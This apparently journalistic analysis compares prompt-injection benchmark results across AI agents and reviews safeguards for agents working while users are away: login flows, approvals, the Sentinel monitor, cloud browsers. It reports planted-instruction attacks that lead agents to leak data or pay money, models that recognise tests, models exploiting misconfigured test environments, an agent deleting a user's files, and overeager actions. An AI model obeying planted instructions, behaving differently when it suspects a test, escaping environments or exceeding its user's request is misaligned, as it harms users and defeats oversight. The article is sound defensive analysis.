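Anthropic compares companies using a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI developers. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen from a public competition because they worked on several models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

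Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

The benchmark covers programming, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The last resembles browsing, but a good overall score could come mostly from programming tasks. In Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1, most of the successful attacks came from the computer-screen scenarios, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for programming and zero for tool use.

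By then, Gray Swan had enlarged the set to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, apparently mainly because the test had become harder. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, and the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%.

OpenAI's models rank differently in its own test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results for attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

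| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's test, average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Luna was the safest of the three models in OpenAI's test and the least safe in Gray Swan's, so a difference of a point or two in one company's test is a poor reason to choose one model over another. The gap between Claude and its rivals on Gray Swan's benchmark is much larger, but it still comes from one set of attacks.

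Anthropic also paid a company called Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, some of which required the agent to use a browser. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% without it.

The zeros are weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. The drop for Sol is better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help, although more than a quarter of the successful attacks still got through. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in both companies' Chrome extensions. OpenAI also updated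 its reviewer soon after the test.

Security expert Schneier (2026) discussed the July results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

### Results for later models

Anthropic's September browser test had 110 environments. In auto mode, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5. Without safeguards, 29 attempts (2.64%) succeeded against Fable 5.1.

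Of those 29 successful attacks, 20 were against Opus 4.8, an older model. When Fable 5.1 receives a request that looks like dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology, a classifier can pass it to an older Claude model, and 11% of attempts were passed to Opus 4.8. About 17% of the attempts that Opus 4.8 handled succeeded, compared with under 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself. A safeguard against misuse by the user had thus made the agent easier for a web page to hijack. The single success against Fable 5 in auto mode also followed a switch to Opus 4.8.

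The same system card shows how much a model's score can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker for programming tasks, using more varied attacks. Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93% without page classifiers and 18.21% with them, compared with 2.68% and 0.39% for the previous attacker. The new attacker was trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test and had 200 attempts at each, which a real attacker would rarely get. The test didn't include the action classifier, so the results don't contradict the zeros for auto mode.

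OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of hidden attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training, and the results cover agents in general, not just browsers.

Another difficulty is that the models released in November increasingly recognize tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a similar finding from OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that suspects a test might treat planted text more cautiously than it would on an ordinary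 shopping page, so a low attack success rate could make it look safer than it is. Auto mode's action classifier is probably less affected, because it can block a bad action whether or not the agent suspected the page.

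## August to December 2026: agents that work while the user is away

Claude in Chrome's action classifier approves clicks for a user who is usually at the computer. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Meta released agents that run on the companies' machines and keep working after the user closes the laptop. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reported that the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes. Its successor, ChatGPT Work, launched in July. OpenAI says it can work on a project for hours, and it can also run tasks on a schedule.

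Hardly anyone will watch a browser for that long. The user's role shrinks to signing in, answering approval requests and looking at a record of what the agent did, sometimes long afterward.

### Watch mode and the cloud browser

Watch mode paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user left. By contrast, OpenAI explains that a task in ChatGPT Work's cloud browser continues after the user leaves the conversation or turns off the phone, and pauses only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. OpenAI's guide covers site permissions, confirmations and takeover, but it doesn't mention watch mode. *ChatGPT*, the index of OpenAI's help pages, lists Atlas, which kept a form of the watch mode rule, as retired. The cloud browser probably has no such rule, because it is meant to work while the user is away, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

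A user who is away can't interrupt the agent between approvals. When Operator mistakenly removed email labels in bulk, someone watching the mailbox might have stopped it halfway, but a user who was away would have found out only afterwards, if at all.

### Signing in to ChatGPT Work

At its launch in July, the cloud browser avoided most of these problems because it worked only on public pages. OpenAI warned that a task would stop if a site required a login or a payment. A hijacked agent had no signed-in websites to exploit, but it could still misuse information from apps the user had connected to ChatGPT.

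OpenAI lifted that limit in August. A login now works like this:

1. The agent reaches a supported login page and pauses.
2. A second model checks the request, and the place where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing or deception.
3. ChatGPT shows the user a sign-in form with the site's address and a preview of the page. The user can also inspect the live website.
4. The user enters a username and password, and a security code if the site wants one. The form sends them directly to the remote browser.
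5. The agent resumes in the signed-in session.

The model doesn't see the username or password, and OpenAI says it doesn't store them. Filling in a short form on a phone is easier than steering a remote browser on one, as in Operator's takeover. The form also avoids handing back a page that still shows what the user typed, as can happen in a takeover. If the agent gets stuck on a task, the user can still take over through a link that works on a phone or a computer.

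The phishing check matters because the form could make a fake site more convincing. If a misled agent opened a copy of the ticket site, the password request would appear in ChatGPT and look much like a genuine one. OpenAI gives no recall or false positive rate for the model that does the checking, so the user should still read the address, the one part of the preview that a fake site can't copy exactly.

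A login request can also go unanswered for hours. Suppose that at nine in the morning the user asks the agent to book the Friday train, then goes into a meeting. The agent finds a £52 ticket at ten past nine and asks the user to sign in, but the user doesn't reply until one o'clock. Jiang and colleagues worried about pages that change in the few seconds between an agent's look and its click. Here the gap is almost four hours, and the fare may well have gone up. After the login, the agent has to check the fare again and show the current one when it asks the user to confirm the payment.

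The messages users rely on can fail too. In July, OpenAI listed a fault in which the final screenshot was occasionally blank even though the task had succeeded. It advised people to check the result before trying again. A user who retried without checking could make a duplicate booking.

### What ChatGPT Work still asks about

By default, ChatGPT asks before the cloud browser opens a new website. If the user selects "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. The user can also select "Always allow", which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Users can allow or block particular sites, and these choices override the general setting.

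Comparing prices on a dozen sites could mean a dozen requests under the default, so many people will presumably choose the automatic review. That is probably a reasonable tradeoff for public pages. But checking an address doesn't reveal what strangers have written on the page, so the ticket site with the planted review would pass.

Even with permission to open a site, ChatGPT is designed to ask separately in the chat before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or similar commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. As with Operator, this safeguard depends on the model identifying such actions. OpenAI hasn't published a recall figure for the cloud browser like the 91% it reported for ChatGPT agent.

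A third set of permissions applies when ChatGPT uses a connected app, such as a mail or calendar service, instead of the browser. The user can let it only read, also take low-risk actions, or do everything. OpenAI says that actions such as sending messages, editing or deleting files, changing security settings, making purchases and sharing sensitive data may need further review. ChatGPT may also refuse some requests instead of asking.

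### Sessions that outlast the task

The agent stays signed in after the task ends. Notebookcheck therefore argued that the session cookie left in the cloud browser was a bigger problem than the password.

A user who logs in to a ticket site on Monday to book a train may have forgotten about the login by Thursday, when the agent reads an unrelated page containing malicious instructions. If the agent follows them, it can still use the ticket account. Operator also left users signed in, but they started each task and could watch it. ChatGPT Work can start a scheduled task while the user is asleep.

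The user can revoke access by clearing the cookies for one site or all sites in the cloud browser's settings. This signs the agent out, because it has no other copy of the cookie. It wouldn't necessarily stop a thief who had already copied the cookie, since the site may keep accepting it until the session expires. After a suspected attack, it is safer to end all sessions from the account's own security page, if the site offers that. Clearing cookies also doesn't affect connected apps, so someone who wants to keep ChatGPT out of a mailbox may have to disconnect the mail app as well as clear the mail site's cookies.

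### Dots

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. On 2 December, OpenAI began opening dots to everyone on the $20-a-month Plus plan, including subscribers in Europe.

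A dot's owner gives it a standing role, so the instructions are necessarily broad. OpenAI had advised users of ChatGPT agent to avoid open-ended prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." A year later, the company was advertising dots as agents "built to handle everything". The old advice was sound, because an action classifier or a human reviewer can judge an action only against what the user asked for. A request for a Friday train under £60 rules out far more actions than a request to take care of somebody's travel.

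OpenAI also promised in its December announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), that dots would be less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, but would still check before important actions. If users see fewer unnecessary questions, they should read the remaining ones more carefully. But a dot might wrongly treat an old permission as covering something new. Most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own action classifier were errors of this kind.

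Purchases that a dot makes through ChatGPT's Wallet have a firmer check. The Wallet shows the items, the total and the means of payment, and the user completes the purchase with Face ID or a fingerprint, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Were A $100 Feature* reports. A hijacked agent can't supply a fingerprint, even though it can press a "confirm" button. If the ticket site already has the user's card on file, though, the dot might be able to pay there without the Wallet, leaving the ordinary confirmation as the main protection.

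Users can check on a dot by opening its computer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). In December OpenAI added an activity view that lists what the dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and lets users stop tasks. For someone who checks twice a day, this is more useful than a live view of the browser. But "finished" is the dot's own account of a task, or at least a summary of it, so a booking would be listed as finished even if the ticket was for the wrong day.

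Dots also have more ways to receive planted instructions than an agent that only browses. ChatGPT's automations can now start when something changes in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel. An outsider who can post there may be able to decide when the agent runs as well as what it reads. Only the owner can text a dot, but OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses so that people can copy them into conversations. A dot will be much more exposed if strangers can write to that address.

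Engadget says a dot can control the user's own PC if the user connects it. The separate cloud computer then offers less isolation, and the dot may be able to reach any accounts open on the PC. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* says dots can also sign in to websites with passwords from managers such as 1Password.

Stopping a task doesn't erase what a dot has learned. Users can ask the dot not to use a piece of information, but they can't delete individual memories. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that the only way to clear the context a dot retains is to delete the dot. If a hostile page has planted a false phone number in that context, the user can't remove it without losing everything useful that the dot remembers. Deleting the dot leaves separate ChatGPT chats, files and memories in place.

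### Muse and its Sentinel

Meta released Muse three weeks before dots. Like dots, it keeps working after the user closes the app, and Meta expects it to take on long jobs, such as selling a car or lowering a bill. The agent fills in forms and negotiates for the user. Meta (2026) says each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, which other people's agents can't reach. This should keep an attack on one user's agent from spreading directly to another's.

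The main safeguard is a second agent on the same machine, called the Sentinel, which Meta keeps apart from Muse at the system level. An action that goes out to the internet passes through these stages:

1. Muse decides on an action, such as sending an email, and tries to make the request.
2. The Sentinel intercepts the request before it leaves the machine.
3. If the action is one the user has already authorized and the risk is low, the Sentinel can let it through.
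4. For a sensitive action, such as a purchase, the Sentinel asks the user. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, reports that the request appears on the user's device.
5. If the user approves, the request goes out. Otherwise it stays on the machine.

In Operator, the model taking an action was also responsible for asking the user to confirm it. A hijacked Muse can't skip that step, because the Sentinel controls all its outgoing requests. The Sentinel still has to identify which requests are sensitive. Opening a web page, searching a shop and submitting a complaint all send data to a website, and requiring the user to approve each one would make the agent useless.

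The Sentinel also cannot easily detect whether a permitted action is a good idea. For example, a request to book Thursday's train goes to the same ticket site as a request to book Friday's. James's export of Muse's files presumably passed the same check, which makes sense, since the machine's owner had asked for it.

Negotiation is a harder case. Meta's examples of actions that need approval are sending an email and making a purchase. If the agent accepts £4,000 for the user's car in a marketplace chat, it is doing neither, but the buyer may reasonably treat the message as a promise. Meta's wording leaves room for other sensitive actions, so Muse may ask for approval here too.

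Meta executives told Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Meta therefore lets users limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. For example, a user can let the agent buy one train ticket before Friday without letting it buy tickets in general. This is a better way to reduce approval requests than leaving the agent to infer what an earlier approval covered, although users have to think about limits in advance.

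Users can also disconnect a service at any time. They can review what Meta calls a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. The plans are more useful than the history to a user who is away, because the user can still stop a wrong plan.

Meta's announcement describes a design but includes no figures for how many harmful requests the Sentinel blocks or how many harmless ones it holds up. Mathrubhumi also reported that the product had glitches and security vulnerabilities before the launch.

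The three products handle an absent user as follows.

| | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The user fills in a form, and the session persists | Can use a password manager such as 1Password | Uses stored credentials it can't see |
| Approval | Bookings, payments and other commitments | "Important actions"; a face or fingerprint scan for Wallet purchases | Sensitive actions such as emails and purchases |
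| Checking on the agent | Progress in the chat; takeover by link | Activity view; the dot's computer | Audit trail of past and planned actions |
| Withdrawing access | Clear the site's cookies | Stop tasks; delete the dot to clear its context | Change or disconnect each service |

### Automatic monitoring in Anthropic's tests

When a company tests an agent, there is often no user waiting for the result either, so software has to monitor the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over the records of recent tests and found badly configured environments that models had taken advantage of, but no case in which this compromised an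 outside system.

These checks mainly concern whether an agent crosses the boundary of its test environment. An agent that works for a user needs the live web, so it crosses no such boundary when it opens an unfamiliar site, and a form it submits there by mistake looks technically the same as any other. If a user asked an agent to find out about a nearby burglary and it sent the police a false tip through an online form, a monitor would have to check whether the agent should have sent the police a form at all.

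### Mistakes that no attacker caused

Most safeguards that companies developed after Operator were aimed at prompt injection, but some evidence suggests that ordinary mistakes are more common. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that most of the events flagged in its monitoring of agents didn't stem from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misunderstood something or was too eager to reach the user's goal. The true proportions could be different, because monitoring may miss a careful attack more easily than a clumsy deletion.

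In a well-known example, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to email, and by Yue's account it deleted files from Yue's Mac. A page classifier looks for planted instructions, and there may be none in a case like this. Hiding passwords doesn't help either when the user has deliberately granted access.

Limits on what the agent may touch apply whether it is under attack or simply makes a mistake. If Muse can read email but not send it, it can't email the wrong person in either case. Unless the task had started at the tip form's address, Mozilla's form rule would probably stop the false police tip, because such forms normally have a free-text field. A gate like the one in Chrome's design, which checks whether a new site is relevant to the task, might allow the tip, because a police website is relevant to a burglary.

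Action classifiers can catch mistakes as well as attacks, but mistakes seem harder to catch. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, the classifier missed a larger share of overeager actions than of attempts to steal data. Overeager actions are harder to spot because they usually take what the user wanted too far, whereas sending a private file to an unknown server fits almost no request.

A confirmation can stop a mistake if it shows the user the detail that is wrong. The wording matters even more for an absent user than it did with Operator, because someone reading the confirmation on a phone may not have seen the page or remember the task clearly. For example, "Pay £52 for Leeds to Edinburgh, Thursday 08:15?" gives someone who wanted Friday a fair chance of noticing the mistake, while "Book the train?" doesn't show the day.

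Some errors will still get through, and the damage depends on how soon somebody notices them and whether they can be undone. Google DeepMind used its research to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, another of Google's agents, so that staff can respond as problems such as accidental deletions emerge. For purchases, Meta's Muse has the protections of Link, the payment service it uses, which include free returns and a return guarantee on eligible items. These would help if Muse bought the wrong shoes, but not if an agent emailed the wrong person or sent a false report to the police, because the recipient can read the message as soon as it arrives.
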